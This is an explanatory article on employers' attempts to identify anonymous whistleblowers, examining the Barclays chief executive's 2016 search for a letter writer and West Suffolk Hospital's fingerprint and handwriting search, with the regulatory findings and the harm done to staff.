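# Employer attempts to unmask anonymous whistleblowers and their consequences

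## What anonymous reporting is and why employers try to trace reporters

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger they have learned of, usually at work, to a manager, an internal hotline, a regulator or the press. Many withhold their names because the people they report on often have power over their jobs. Some employers investigate the allegation without trying to identify the whistleblower, but others do try. In the best documented case, in 2016, Jes Staley, chief executive of the British bank Barclays, told security staff to trace the author of a letter to the board. Hospitals and public authorities have run similar searches, and leak investigations at AI companies now raise the same questions.

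### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is anonymous when the recipient does not know who made it. In the Barclays letter, for example, the writer signed as "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term shareholder.

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and has promised not to tell others. CIRAS, an independent British service for health and safety concerns, accepts only confidential reports. According to CIRAS's *Confidential vs anonymous reporting*, its analysts question the reporter in detail, pass the concern to the company without anything that could identify a person, and bring back the company's answer. They destroy the identifying details once the report closes.

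Confidentiality fails when someone who knows the reporter's name passes it on, which can happen without ill will. INWO, the whistleblowing officer for Scotland's health service, describes a case in which human resources staff followed their usual process and shared a reporter's paperwork with several colleagues, not realising that this breached the reporter's confidentiality.

An anonymous reporter does not have to trust anyone to keep their name secret, but the content of the report can still identify them. According to *Why staying anonymous isn't as safe as it seems*, a guide from the UK whistleblowing charity Protect, the risk depends on who else knows the information, how large the organisation is and what details the reporter has included. If a report describes a meeting that only four people attended, encrypting it will do little to hide who wrote it.

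### Unmasking attempts and leak investigations

An unmasking attempt is any step an employer takes to learn who made an anonymous report, whether or not it succeeds. The Bury Mercury reported that managers at West Suffolk Hospital in England sought fingerprints and handwriting samples from clinicians to find the author of an anonymous letter. Much smaller steps also count, such as checking who opened a file or asking a colleague to guess the author from the writing style.

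A leak investigation tries to find out who passed company information to outsiders. It becomes an unmasking attempt when the source was reporting wrongdoing or danger, rather than, for example, selling a manufacturer's price list to a rival.

The West Suffolk search was both a leak investigation and a search for a whistleblower. NHS England's *West Suffolk Review* (2021) records that the letter went in October 2018 to a relative of a patient who had died at the hospital, so information had left the organisation. But the writer was also raising concerns about the patient's care. An employer that treats such a search only as a leak investigation can overlook its duties to the reporter.

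### The regulators

Financial regulators have produced much of the detailed evidence on unmasking attempts, and four appear repeatedly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of UK financial firms and their staff. New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises lenders, financial technology companies and other financial businesses operating in the state, and can bring enforcement actions against them, according to LexBlog's *NYDFS Departing Superintendent Gives Parting Gift*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, describes its mandate as protecting investors, maintaining fair and efficient markets and helping businesses raise capital. Mayer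 Brown's *New York Subjects State Licensees to Whistleblower Protections* (2019) lists the SEC among the US agencies with rules or guidance to encourage reports and protect the people who make them.

The PRA and FCA fined Staley in May 2018. NYDFS fined Barclays and its New York branch $15 million that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018).

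### The reasons employers give

Employers often say that the report is malicious. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), Staley believed that the letter was false and malicious, and that its author was probably a former associate outside the bank.

Distrust of anonymity can strengthen the belief that a report is malicious. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*, a summary of the NYDFS findings, describes an influential senior figure at Barclays who let it be known that people who would not sign their complaints did not deserve a hearing. But fear of retaliation, meaning dismissal, discipline or other harm because of a report, explains a missing name just as well as spite does. A malicious allegation may also still be true, and Staley himself thought some of the historic claims about his colleague were correct.

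Barclays' own policy allowed staff to identify an anonymous reporter only after the bank's whistleblowing office, the team that receives and investigates reports, had found the allegations both false and malicious, regardless of what an executive believed.

A second common reason is to protect the person accused. Staley saw the letter as an attempt to "assassinate" his colleague's character, and he thought the bank owed its employees protection from that. The concern is legitimate, because someone facing an unsigned accusation cannot point out that the accuser has a grudge, and may suffer from rumour even if the accusation is false. To clear that person, though, investigators need to reach a finding on the allegations, which they can often do without knowing who made them. The Barclays whistleblowing office concluded that the allegations were unsubstantiated, although nobody at the bank had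 identified the author.

Some employers try to trace reporters only because they want to ask them questions. An unsigned letter may omit the date, place or document needed to check it. INWO's *Anonymity and unnamed concerns* warns that such gaps may prevent an effective investigation, and Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* reports that opponents of anonymous reporting often cite lack of detail. This is the most sympathetic reason for tracing a reporter, but an employer can first try to contact the person without identifying them. The FCA and PRA's joint consultation on new rules for banks and insurers, *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015), notes that firms may still be able to communicate with people who conceal their identity, for instance through telephone appointments. Protect adds that some reporting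 platforms now carry messages in both directions.

Fear of further disclosures is harder to separate from a wish to silence the reporter. After a second letter arrived at Barclays, Staley suspected a campaign that could damage his ability to hire senior people from competitors. The PRA found that he ordered the search "with a view to pre-empting further allegations". Knowing the writer's name helps prevent further letters only if the employer then persuades, exposes or pressures the writer. The PRA held that Staley should have avoided any step that others could see as pressure to withdraw the complaint or not repeat it.

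The last reason employers try to trace reporters is to protect secrets, which is typical of leak investigations. Companies have lawful grounds to guard customer data, medical records and unreleased products, and a source who has passed on one file may pass on another. This argument is weaker when the secret is evidence of wrongdoing, because the search then also protects the wrongdoing. As the FCA and PRA pointed out, UK law may still protect people who take their concerns outside the organisation, to regulators or the press.

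### The reason they rarely give

An employer can retaliate only against someone it has identified or at least suspects, so punishment is an obvious motive for trying to trace a reporter. Employers have good reason not to admit this motive, because UK law forbids them to dismiss or victimise a worker for making a legally protected report. Barclays' policy openly allowed discipline, but only for people who made false and malicious reports. At other organisations, outsiders have to infer the motive from how the employer treats people who speak up.

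At West Suffolk, the official inquiry found that an anaesthetist who had raised concerns about a self-medicating colleague faced many complaints from hospital management, according to a news report republished by the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2021). The same management later ordered fingerprinting of the anonymous letter. This sequence gave staff a reason to expect punishment, though it does not prove that managers meant to punish the letter's author.

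In the Barclays case, however, the PRA did not say that Staley wanted to punish the reporter. According to a Bank of England news release, the investigation found a failure of care but no breach of the duty to act with integrity. Good intentions at the start of a search still give a reporter only limited protection, because managers cannot forget the name once they know it, and they or their successors may later decide that person's pay, promotion or redundancy.

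### How a failed attempt does harm

If the search finds nobody, the reporter may suffer no direct harm. But other staff learn of the search when security asks for an envelope, human resources handles the request, or managers ask clinicians for fingerprints. The news spreads, and colleagues come to see reporting as less safe.

An employer's failed attempt to identify an anonymous reporter does not reassure other employees, because they learn that the employer is willing to search. The risk of being identified is the chance that the employer searches multiplied by the chance that a search succeeds. Suppose an employee had put these at 5% and 50%, for an overall risk of 2.5%. She then hears that the chief executive ordered a search that failed. She might lower the chance of success to 40% but raise the chance of a search to 60%, which brings her estimate of the overall risk to 24%. These figures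 are invented, but the estimate would rise for anyone who had assumed that the employer would not search. The result is a chilling effect, in which people make fewer reports because they fear identification or punishment.

Regulators have reasoned similarly. Maria Vullo, then head of NYDFS, said that Staley had created an atmosphere in which "employees might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns, according to City A.M.'s *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal*. The PRA was more guarded. In its notice to Staley, it said the gravest harm would have come from a successful search, and that damage to the whistleblowing culture "would have been high" if he had identified the authors. But in its *Written Notice* (2018) to the bank, the PRA also saw a risk that the failed search would have a lasting effect on that culture.

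Others drew the inference in public. In *Barclays*, a comment piece for The Independent, Moore (2018) questioned whether whistleblowers could still be confident about coming forward. In BBC News' *West Suffolk Hospital*, four doctors criticised a "breakdown of trust" after the requests for fingerprints. The doctors' account is the closest of these to direct evidence because it comes from people at the hospital. The rest are judgements about what staff would probably conclude, and are not based on the number of reports before and after a search.

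### Why legal remedies do not replace anonymity

Reporters may want anonymity even though the law offers them some protection. Under the UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker who is dismissed or victimised for a protected report can seek compensation from the employer at an employment tribunal. The FCA and PRA identified the weakness of this protection in 2015: "A remedy is, however, only available after the event". The PRA repeated the point to Barclays three years later.

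A tribunal can help only after the reporter has lost the job or endured the bullying and then brought a case. An award may replace lost wages, but it does less for someone the rest of the industry now regards as disloyal. The regulators named the fear of never finding another job in the sector as a particular concern. They also noted gaps in the Act, which arguably does not cover self-employed contractors. They therefore concluded that firms should offer confidentiality, to give people some comfort before they speak. The argument is stronger for anonymity, which works before any harm occurs and does not require the reporter to trust the recipient.

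Anonymity best prevents retaliation, but it can weaken the legal case of a reporter who suffers it anyway, and reporters may not know this. A claimant must show that the report was the reason for the bad treatment. Protect explains that an employer that has quietly worked out who wrote an anonymous report can say it never knew, which makes the link much harder to prove. Transparency International argues that people who report anonymously should have full protection if others later identify them without their consent. DLA Piper's *Amendments to the Whistleblower law in Japan create new obligations* describes a 2025 amendment that goes further by prohibiting unjustified attempts to identify whistleblowers.

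### Why the known cases are not typical

The only known unmasking attempts are those that somebody exposed. According to KYC360, the Barclays board commissioned an investigation only after someone reported Staley's own conduct to it in January 2017, about five months after the search had ended. Without that second report, the search might have stayed unknown outside a small group. At West Suffolk, managers asked doctors for fingerprints, which made the attempt hard to hide.

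A quiet attempt to identify a reporter leaves much less evidence. An administrator who reads access logs may not need help from anyone likely to object, and if the reporter is dismissed months later, colleagues may think the dismissal is ordinary. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent clumsy searches and searches at strictly regulated institutions. It is less clear whether they also overrepresent failed searches. A successful search can stay hidden because the employer denies knowing the reporter's name, but it can also harm the reporter, who then has good reason to sue and talk to journalists.

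Nobody can tell from such a record how often employers try to identify anonymous reporters or how often they succeed. The PRA required Barclays to report, for each year from 2018 to 2020, how many times it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The Bank of England described the requirements as the first of their kind for whistleblowing at a regulated firm. The requirements applied to only one banking group, and its managers knew the regulator would see the figures.

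## How the Barclays chief executive tried to trace a letter writer in 2016

Three regulators investigated the Barclays search, and their published accounts cover it almost day by day. The PRA and FCA gave nearly identical chronologies in their notices to Staley. NYDFS gave its own version in a consent order, a settlement that Barclays accepted in December 2018. The regulators agree on the main events but differ on how clearly colleagues warned Staley in July 2016, just before he ordered the search for a second time. His explanation is much easier to accept under one version than the other.

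### The two letters

The first letter, dated 15 June 2016 and addressed to the chairman, reached a board member on 21 June. The writer, "John Q. Public", raised concerns of a personal nature about an executive Barclays had recently hired. The writer also questioned the recruitment process and asked what Staley had known and done about the same concerns at a previous employer. Copies had supposedly gone to other board members, but not to Staley.

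Group Compliance had the letter the same day and considered it a whistleblow, according to the PRA, and the whistleblowing office later opened a case. *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions* (Cooley and Robinson, 2019) describes a less orderly start, in which people at the bank did not immediately recognise the letter as a whistleblowing complaint and it circulated among senior executives. Both accounts may be true, since several people had copies.

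By 23 June Staley also had the letter. The BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* notes that under the bank's procedures it should have gone to the whistleblowing office. Whoever gave it to Staley missed the earliest chance to prevent the search. The UK notices do not name that person. Bloomberg's *Staley's Whistle-Blower Hunt Places Barclays Tenure at Risk* (2017) reported that regulators would look into who it was.

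A member of the bank's Executive Committee and another senior employee then asked Staley to address the board about the letter. He told the directors that the personal issues were in the past and that he had made sure human resources ran a suitable recruitment process without him. He added that he had not made the hiring decision and still thought the executive was a good choice.

According to KYC360, NYDFS criticised the directors for not making sure that Staley stayed out of the investigation and for not supervising the case themselves. It saw nothing wrong in the board hearing from him, since the writer had made an allegation against him. The directors could have told Staley on 23 June, five days before he approached the security team, to leave the letter to Group Compliance. Nobody has explained why they did not. They may have seen him mainly as the person who could answer the letter,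 and forgotten that he was also one of its subjects.

The same day, Staley emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank, and on 26 June he discussed it with another friend. Both had worked with him and with the new executive. The PRA accepted that he wanted to gather support for his colleague in case the letter became public.

The second letter arrived at a Barclays office in New York on 24 June. Its writers described themselves as employees and raised similar concerns. They signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group that the executive had joined, according to *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019).

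### The first instruction and the advice to stop

On 28 June Staley asked Group Security, the bank's security team, to get the first letter from human resources and find out who wrote it. He had worked with the team before on other security matters. The team asked for the letter, but human resources never gave it a copy. It warned colleagues in the United States that they might have to examine a letter and envelope, and asked what their contacts could do to identify a sender.

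According to the PRA and FCA, Staley deliberately left the second letter alone because its writers claimed to be employees and the whistleblowing policy might therefore protect them. Barclays' *Statement re FCA and PRA investigations* (2017) contradicts this. According to its summary of the bank's own investigation, Staley initially asked security to identify who wrote the letters. NYDFS also found that he was trying to identify the writers of both. In the UK regulators' account, Staley was trying, however clumsily, to stay within the policy, whereas in the other account he ignored the distinction between the letters on which his later defence partly rests.

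The next day Staley met the group head of compliance, the general counsel, the human resources director and his own chief of staff. He was told that trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter was generally a bad idea. He was also told that Group Compliance might treat the first letter as whistleblowing, in which case he should neither get involved nor look for the author. The PRA found that Staley had not understood this possibility before the meeting. He was frustrated but accepted the advice. The whistleblowing office told Group Security that tracing the author was unacceptable, and Group Security told its American colleagues that it no longer needed their help. According to the UK account, nobody had yet taken any specific step to identify the writer.

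The New York version is less flattering to the security team. Hamblin reports that the general counsel and the head of human resources told the chief information security officer directly that he was dealing with a whistleblow, "but he pressed on". The head of the whistleblowing office later told him not to continue without express approval from Group Compliance.

When the PRA later assessed how serious the breach was, it gave Staley credit because he "accepted advice from his colleagues to step aside". He did so on 29 June, but he resumed the search twelve days later, when he already knew why his colleagues objected, so having stepped aside earlier does little to excuse the second instruction.

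When colleagues stopped the first search, nobody in Group Compliance made a written record of the advice to Staley, according to the New York findings. Nobody seems to have told the board either. By the end of June 2016, senior people in compliance, legal and human resources knew that the chief executive had asked security to trace someone who had complained about him, but Barclays says the board first learned of the attempt in early 2017. They could have gone to Mike Ashley, who chaired the audit committee and, according to Bloomberg, was the bank's whistleblowers' champion, the senior person whom UK financial rules make responsible for overseeing a firm's whistleblowing arrangements. Perhaps they thought the matter was over, since Staley had agreed to stop.

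### What Staley heard in July

Staley then received several signs that the case was still open. On 5 July the whistleblowing office sent him its monthly report, which listed two linked cases and briefly described an anonymous letter about an employee's past behaviour. On 7 July his office asked the whistleblowing office whether the letters were whistleblows, and it confirmed that they were. Neither Staley nor his office could remember whether anyone told him. According to KYC360's account of the New York findings, his chief of staff received the answer.

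According to the PRA, Group Compliance told Staley by telephone on 8 July that it had not formally finished its investigation but that the allegations about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated. It added that it would not try to trace the writer in a case like this. Staley could not recall the details of the call. He had understood that, because the allegations appeared unsubstantiated, the bank no longer regarded the first letter as a whistleblow. He therefore concluded that he could decide, as chief executive, what to do about it.

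NYDFS described a much firmer warning. In Hamblin's summary, the head of the whistleblowing office told Staley that the letters were still "a whistleblowing matter" and urged him not to try to find out who wrote them. The head also explained that the policy's narrow exceptions did not apply, and had the impression that Staley agreed. KYC360 dates this warning to 9 July, which was a Saturday. The UK date of 8 July seems more likely, because Staley ordered the renewed search on 11 July, and Cooley and Robinson place that search three days after the warning.

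Neither version gives permission to trace the writer. The New York version leaves almost no room for misunderstanding, but the UK version leaves some. A listener who badly wanted to find the author could hear that Group Compliance would not trace the writer and think this described only the department's own plans, without limiting the chief executive.

The two versions may differ partly because Staley himself settled with the UK regulators, whereas Barclays settled with NYDFS. The New York version includes the impression that the head of the whistleblowing office took from the conversation. No document resolves the conflict. After the call, Group Compliance recorded only that it had updated Staley and that there were no follow-up issues or concerns. A two-line email to Staley, repeating that the letters were whistleblows and that he must not look for the author, might have prevented the second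 search and would have made it hard for him to claim a misunderstanding.

### The second search

On 11 July Staley told Group Security that he had clearance to identify the author of the first letter, and asked the team to work with his office. He did not tell the rest of the board or the Executive Committee. He also did not tell Group Compliance, the legal department or human resources, whose heads had all attended the June meeting where he heard the arguments against a search.

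His chief of staff did know, having been at that meeting as well, and had since learned that the whistleblowing office was treating both letters as formal complaints. According to KYC360, NYDFS found it surprising that the chief of staff neither objected nor asked the general counsel or the head of compliance whether they had really cleared the plan. The published accounts give no reason for this silence, though anyone who works directly for a chief executive will find it awkward to check his word with his colleagues. On 12 July Staley's office sent Group Security a copy of the envelope.

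Group Security could also have stopped the search. The whistleblowing office had told it in June that tracing the author was unacceptable and, in the New York version, that it needed express approval from Group Compliance. Staley said he had clearance, but that was not the required approval, and a call to the whistleblowing office would have shown that none existed. The head of security may simply have believed the chief executive.

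The Independent reported in April 2017 that Barclays' head of security, Troels Oerting, faced an internal investigation over his role. That November, Bloomberg's *Barclays Security Head Oerting Is Said to Depart After Absence* (2017) cited two people who said he would probably not return from a leave of absence, for reasons unrelated to the affair.

Group Security had the original envelope sent to a Barclays cybersecurity analyst in the United States. Cooley and Robinson describe the analyst as on temporary assignment to an outside organisation that included law enforcement agents. The analyst got help from an inspector at the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail. According to Hamblin, the inspector heard that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". The letter actually complained about the hiring of an executive,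 and nobody had evidence of a crime.

Postal officials later said that they would not have helped had they known the true nature of the request, Personnel Today reported. The UK notices mention only "contacts in the US" and omit the false description of the letter. Hamblin does not suggest that Staley chose the words. But Staley had given the task to people whose job was to investigate threats, so it is not very surprising that they presented the letter as one.

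On 27 July the contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage purchase, and Staley received these details the same day. With video from the post office, they might have been enough to pick out the buyer.

The day after, Staley attended a board meeting at which directors noted how the whistleblowing policy applied to anonymous correspondence. They also approved new terms of reference for the audit committee, which made it responsible for ensuring that management could handle disclosures by "any person (including anonymous disclosures)". The directors did not know about the search for the letter writer. Staley could have connected it with the discussion, but on 2 August he texted Group Security to ask for an update.

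Group Security replied that it was trying to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not obtain the footage and had not identified the author. Berkowitz (2019), in *Banks and Whistleblowers*, writes that the postal employee did view videos. This may not conflict with the UK account, since an inspector could have watched recordings that Barclays never received. Staley then asked whether there was any way to respond to the author, and on 5 August Group Security said no. The regulators found no later messages between them about the search, which ended because there were no more leads, without anyone at the bank intervening.

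### Staley's explanation

Staley said he was protecting a colleague. In an April 2017 memo to staff seen by Bloomberg, he described the letter as an "unfair personal attack" intended to "maliciously smear" the colleague over personal issues from years earlier. He admitted he "got too personally involved" and should have left the matter to compliance. POGO's *Financial Sector Whistleblower Safeguards* cites news reports that he wanted to find the writer to urge him to "stop the harassment".

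He also believed the whistleblowing policy did not cover the first letter. The writer claimed to represent a shareholder and wrote partly about events at another company, and Staley suspected someone who had worked there with him and the executive. The Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA and PRA jointly fine Mr James Staley £642,430* confirms that the policy protected only employees, as he believed, and adds that rules requiring firms to protect "any person" who raised a concern took effect only in September 2016, a month after the search ended.

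Other evidence favours Staley. An executive told Bloomberg that earlier in 2016 Staley had praised a junior trader for reporting a senior colleague, and had promised to look after the trader when the bank set pay. Simmons & Simmons, the law firm that investigated for the board, concluded that he "honestly, but mistakenly" believed he could identify the author. The FCA classed his breach as negligent, which is less serious than deliberate or reckless. His behaviour in July partly fits that view, since someone who knew the search was forbidden would probably not have run it through his own office and asked about it by text.

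Staley had much weaker grounds than he thought for believing that the writer was an outsider. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can easily pose as a shareholder, so the whistleblowing office did not distinguish between internal and external sources when it investigated anonymous reports. His reasoning was also circular. According to the PRA, he wanted to identify the sender partly to prove that the letters were not whistleblows. But he was entitled to look for the writer only if the first letter was not a whistleblow, so he needed to settle that question before the search.

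The second letter made Staley's position worse. Its writers said they were employees, and he recognised that the policy might protect them. He also thought it likely that the same people had written both letters. If so, finding out who wrote the first letter would also identify someone who wrote the second, whom he had supposedly decided to leave alone. The PRA and FCA held that he should have seen this, and would have if he had consulted Group Compliance properly.

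Staley was the wrong person to judge the letter because part of it was about him. He had instigated the executive's hiring, although he took no part in the interviews, and according to the FCA he had known of some of the allegations when he worked at the previous employer. This made him a key witness in the investigation. He may well have sincerely wanted to protect the executive, but a search that did so would also have protected him, and he could not reliably separate the two motives. He also sent a copy of the letter to a friend outside the bank, which was inconsistent with shielding the executive from damaging personal allegations.

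After 29 June, Staley knew that the first letter might be a whistleblow and that three senior colleagues opposed any search. The PRA found that he nevertheless failed to get express confirmation that the position had changed, did not tell Group Compliance what he planned to do, and made no record of the call or his reasons. If he had asked directly, he would have learned that the letter was still a whistleblow and that any decision to trace its author belonged to Group Compliance.

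His explanation is therefore fairly convincing for the first instruction, which he gave before anyone had told him that the first letter might be whistleblowing, but weak for the second. Even in the UK version, he relied on his own reading of a phone call when he did what colleagues had advised against less than two weeks before. If the New York version is right, he had heard an explicit warning three days earlier.

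### How the board found out

Staley had ordered the search partly to prevent further allegations. It came to light in early 2017, when an employee raised concerns about the search and other matters, including whether the bank's whistleblowing procedures were adequate. Berkowitz describes this report as a third anonymous letter, sent in January.

Sir Gerry Grimstone, the deputy chairman, led the investigation on behalf of the board, which hired Simmons & Simmons. Barclays notified the PRA and FCA in early March, once it had preliminary findings. The bank called this prompt, but NYDFS found that Barclays had failed to report to NYDFS immediately after discovering the misconduct, according to Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018).

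The PRA and FCA opened their investigations on 7 April 2017. Three days later Barclays made the affair public, announced a formal reprimand for Staley and said the board still had unanimous confidence in him. Staley apologised to the board. Bloomberg Law reported that the head of NYDFS later praised his "commendable and constructive steps" to accept responsibility. Barclays said its security team had not identified the author of the first letter and had taken no further steps to do so.

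## How two hospitals and a Japanese prefecture searched for anonymous writers

Barclays never found its letter writers. Managers at West Suffolk Hospital in England went much further than Staley and settled on a doctor who probably had nothing to do with the letter they were investigating. In Winkler County, Texas, a sheriff correctly identified two nurses, who then lost their jobs and faced possible prison sentences. In Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan, the government identified and punished a senior official, who died a few months later.

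### The letter to a widower in West Suffolk

Susan Warby had emergency bowel surgery at West Suffolk Hospital in July 2018. Staff connected glucose solution instead of saline to the line in her artery, and nobody noticed until the following evening. She died in intensive care about five weeks after the operation. A coroner later found that she had died of a natural illness, but that unnecessary insulin, which staff gave her because of false blood test results, had contributed to her death.

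That October her husband received a typed letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff" in a hand-addressed envelope. The writers blamed the mistake on a consultant anaesthetist. They also said he had once injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, and that the hospital had covered this up.

They were partly right. Christine Outram, who led the independent review that NHS England published, confirmed that in November 2017 an anaesthetist with back pain, whom she calls Dr A, had given himself intravenous drugs while responsible for an unconscious patient. When the incident came to light four months later, two directors let him keep working without restrictions, against the advice of senior anaesthetists. He later received a written warning. Dr A was in theatre for Warby's operation, but the fluid error was not his fault. The hospital had also started investigating the error and told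 the family about it before the letter went out.

Theatre staff may not have known any of this, because the hospital treated Dr A's case as confidential. Outram therefore thought the writers were more likely to have sincerely believed in a cover-up than to have acted out of malice.

### The decision to search for the author

The hospital learned of the letter on 20 December 2018, when its deputy chief nurse phoned the widower about another matter. The police already had the letter. They had found fingerprints on the envelope and decided not to open a criminal investigation.

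At a meeting the next day, managers noted two lines of enquiry: the allegation about the anaesthetist, and a possible data breach, since the writer had known Warby's home address. The executives dropped the first because they were confident they had dealt properly with both the self-injection and the fluid error, leaving the question of who had sent the letter.

The executives said they were looking for the author because they considered the letter a malicious attempt to undermine colleagues, and the chief executive told Outram that it would be hard to explain the malice without knowing whose it was. This is close to Staley's circular reasoning, because the executives needed the author's name to establish the malice that was supposed to justify looking for the name.

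The data breach was a better reason for the search. The hospital told BBC News that someone had inappropriately accessed and shared confidential patient information, and Outram accepted that the hospital had to investigate. But an inquiry into the breach could have started by checking how easily staff could find a patient's address without leaving a trace. It turned out to be very easy, so the hospital should have given up hope of finding the author through the records.

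The director of workforce and the chief operating officer ran the search. Their terms of reference, written in March 2019, provided for fingerprints and handwriting samples in case nobody confessed. The chief executive told the chair of the board, and the non-executive director overseeing the case also knew. According to NHS England's review, most of the non-executives found out from the national press in December 2019, after the hospital had already given up on the fingerprints.

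The hospital took legal advice but did not consult the regional NHS office, the doctors' regulator or the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals. It consulted an NHS service that advises on doctors' performance but gave that service incorrect information. Outram could not find an earlier case in which an NHS employer had asked for fingerprints when no crime was suspected.

### How 201 suspects became one

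The investigators began with Warby's electronic records, which staff had accessed more than 26,000 times between her admission and the end of October. They found that 201 people had opened the section showing her address. They cut this list to 131 people, by a method nobody could later explain to Outram, and emailed them all to ask why they had looked. Many were doctors and nurses who had treated Warby, and some could hardly believe they had to justify reading their own patient's notes.

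The records check could find the author only if they had looked up the address under a personal login. The address also appeared on paper notes and sticky labels around the intensive care unit. Several computers in the operating theatres had a shared login, so anyone working there could open the records without leaving a name. The staff who ran the check knew about these gaps and thought the check was only one part of a wider inquiry.

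The check was inconclusive, as they had expected. Outram thought that many NHS organisations would have stopped at that point. The executives instead narrowed the 131 names to seven by looking for people who had no clear reason to open the records, who knew about the events in the letter, or whom another suspect had mentioned.

The second criterion, knowledge of the self-injection, did the most damage. Most people in anaesthetics and the operating theatres had heard something about it, so this criterion ruled out few of them. Managers could be sure only that those who had complained about it knew. Four of the seven suspects had raised concerns about Dr A, three of them about the self-injection itself. Any search that treats knowledge of an allegation as grounds for suspicion will tend to pick out people who have already made it openly.

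Five of the seven were consultants who had given good reasons for opening the records. Two of them could hardly have posted the letter, which had a Peterborough postmark, because one had been overseas on compassionate leave and the other in bed after surgery. The manager whom the chief operating officer appointed to interview the suspects knew none of this when he started and had no experience of forensic work.

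In April and May 2019 he interviewed six of them and asked for fingerprints and handwriting samples. Only one consultant gave fingerprints, which did not match those on the envelope. In August the chief operating officer wrote to the others asking why they had refused. She warned that failing to give an adequate reason could be "evidence which implicates you". The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, called the letter intimidating and pointed out that this was not a criminal investigation.

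### The handwriting evidence

The seventh suspect was a senior anaesthetist whom the review calls Dr C. She was on sick leave and the manager never interviewed her, but months before the hospital asked anyone for a handwriting sample, it had begun to examine writing it believed was hers.

In January 2019 the director of workforce came across an old envelope in her office with only her name written on it. It had contained a petition about junior doctors' pay that Dr C had started. She thought the writing resembled that on the widower's envelope and had both sent to an expert, who found "moderate evidence" that the same person had written them. She told Outram that she had not known whose writing it was. But she then obtained a scan of Dr C's handwriting, and nobody else's, to send to the expert. She held it back after a colleague warned that singling out one person could reflect badly on the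 hospital.

In late August the hospital sent the expert samples from five suspects, including two whom it had already told they were no longer under investigation. He concluded that Dr C had "more likely than not" addressed the envelope, a phrase that the chief executive and chief operating officer both stressed to Outram. According to NHS England's review, however, the phrase corresponded to the fourth of five levels on the expert's scale, and nobody had told him that there were at least 131 possible writers.

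Weak evidence that looks persuasive when there are few possible writers can mean very little when there are many. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the similarities he saw were five times as likely if Dr C had written the envelope as if somebody else had. If the writer must be one of five equally likely people, the chance that it was Dr C is 5 in 9, or about 56%. If the writer could equally be any of 131 people, the chance is 5 in 135, or less than 4%.

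Dr C hired her own expert, who had more of her handwriting to examine and concluded without qualification that she had not written the envelope. Outram also believed she was not the author. Dr C had taken her complaints openly to the medical director, the chief executive and the chair. She had not opened Warby's file after the death. When the letter was posted, she was on sick leave and two non-executive directors were responding well to her concerns, so she had little reason to write to a grieving family.

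### The harm to staff

Dr C was in trouble with her managers before anyone at the hospital had seen the letter. In July 2018 she emailed the chair in confidence about the handling of Dr A. The chair forwarded the email to the chief executive, who invited Dr C to discuss it and then confronted her with complaints about her own conduct. The hospital opened a formal disciplinary investigation in March 2019 and added the allegation about the anonymous letter in September.

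She was on stress-related sick leave for most of the time between those two dates. After she returned, the chief operating officer pressed her to attend interviews earlier than the hospital's occupational health staff advised. The outside investigator interviewed all 25 witnesses the hospital proposed but only six of Dr C's 19, and those six only by telephone. He concluded that there was reasonable support for believing she had written the letter, partly because she had pursued the matter of Dr A so persistently. The hospital dropped the case about 20 months after opening it.

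Dr C had raised her concerns under her own name, but then had to defend herself against the charge of raising them anonymously. Staff who report openly run this risk whenever an employer searches for an anonymous writer with similar complaints, so they too have reason to oppose these searches.

One of the other suspects told Outram that they had feared managers would "fit me up" and had put the family home on the market. Six of the seven were still angry and distressed more than a year later.

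The effect on colleagues is better documented here than at Barclays, because doctors described their own reluctance to report, while regulators in the Barclays case had to infer what staff might think. In September 2019 one of the suspects described the investigation to a meeting of the hospital's senior doctors. According to the minutes, other consultants then said they had been ignored or bullied, and many people felt that speaking out would only cause trouble for themselves. The minutes don't show how much of this was due to the search rather than to earlier disputes, though, and several of the doctors' stories concerned other episodes.

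The CQC inspected the hospital that autumn and found that employees "saw others that had raised concerns be penalised" (BBC News, *West Suffolk Hospital staff 'feared raising concerns', says CQC*). The inspectors downgraded the hospital from outstanding to requiring improvement, although they also found serious problems in maternity care unrelated to the letter.

### Who stopped the search, and who left

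The hospital withdrew its request for fingerprints by October 2019, and the chief executive, Steve Dunn, apologised to staff. It did so under pressure from the doctors and from employees who had contacted the national NHS whistleblowing team, which alerted the CQC. The board had little chance to intervene because most of its independent members did not know about the request.

NHS Improvement, then a national oversight body, commissioned Outram's review in February 2020 at the request of the health department, according to NHS England's *West Suffolk Review published*. The review appeared in December 2021. Outram called the attempt to identify the author disproportionate and its effects "nothing short of disastrous". She also criticised the use of executives' time on a search that was likely to fail. The search had taken about nine months and involved lawyers, a handwriting expert and written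 explanations from 131 staff.

Most of the executives Outram interviewed said they could not imagine asking for fingerprints again. But in July 2020 the chief executive, the director of workforce and the chief operating officer still thought they had needed to at least try to find the author.

By the time the review came out, the senior executives had left their posts. The director of workforce had retired. The chief operating officer, Helen Beck, and the medical director, Nick Jenkins, announced in 2021 that they were stepping down. The Thetford and Brandon Times (2021) reported that the reasons were retirement and personal circumstances, and that Jenkins would stay on part-time as an emergency consultant. HSJ's *West Suffolk chief Steve Dunn steps down* reported Dunn's departure that summer. The Bury Mercury later reported that the hospital trust still employed him while he worked on research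 projects at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank.

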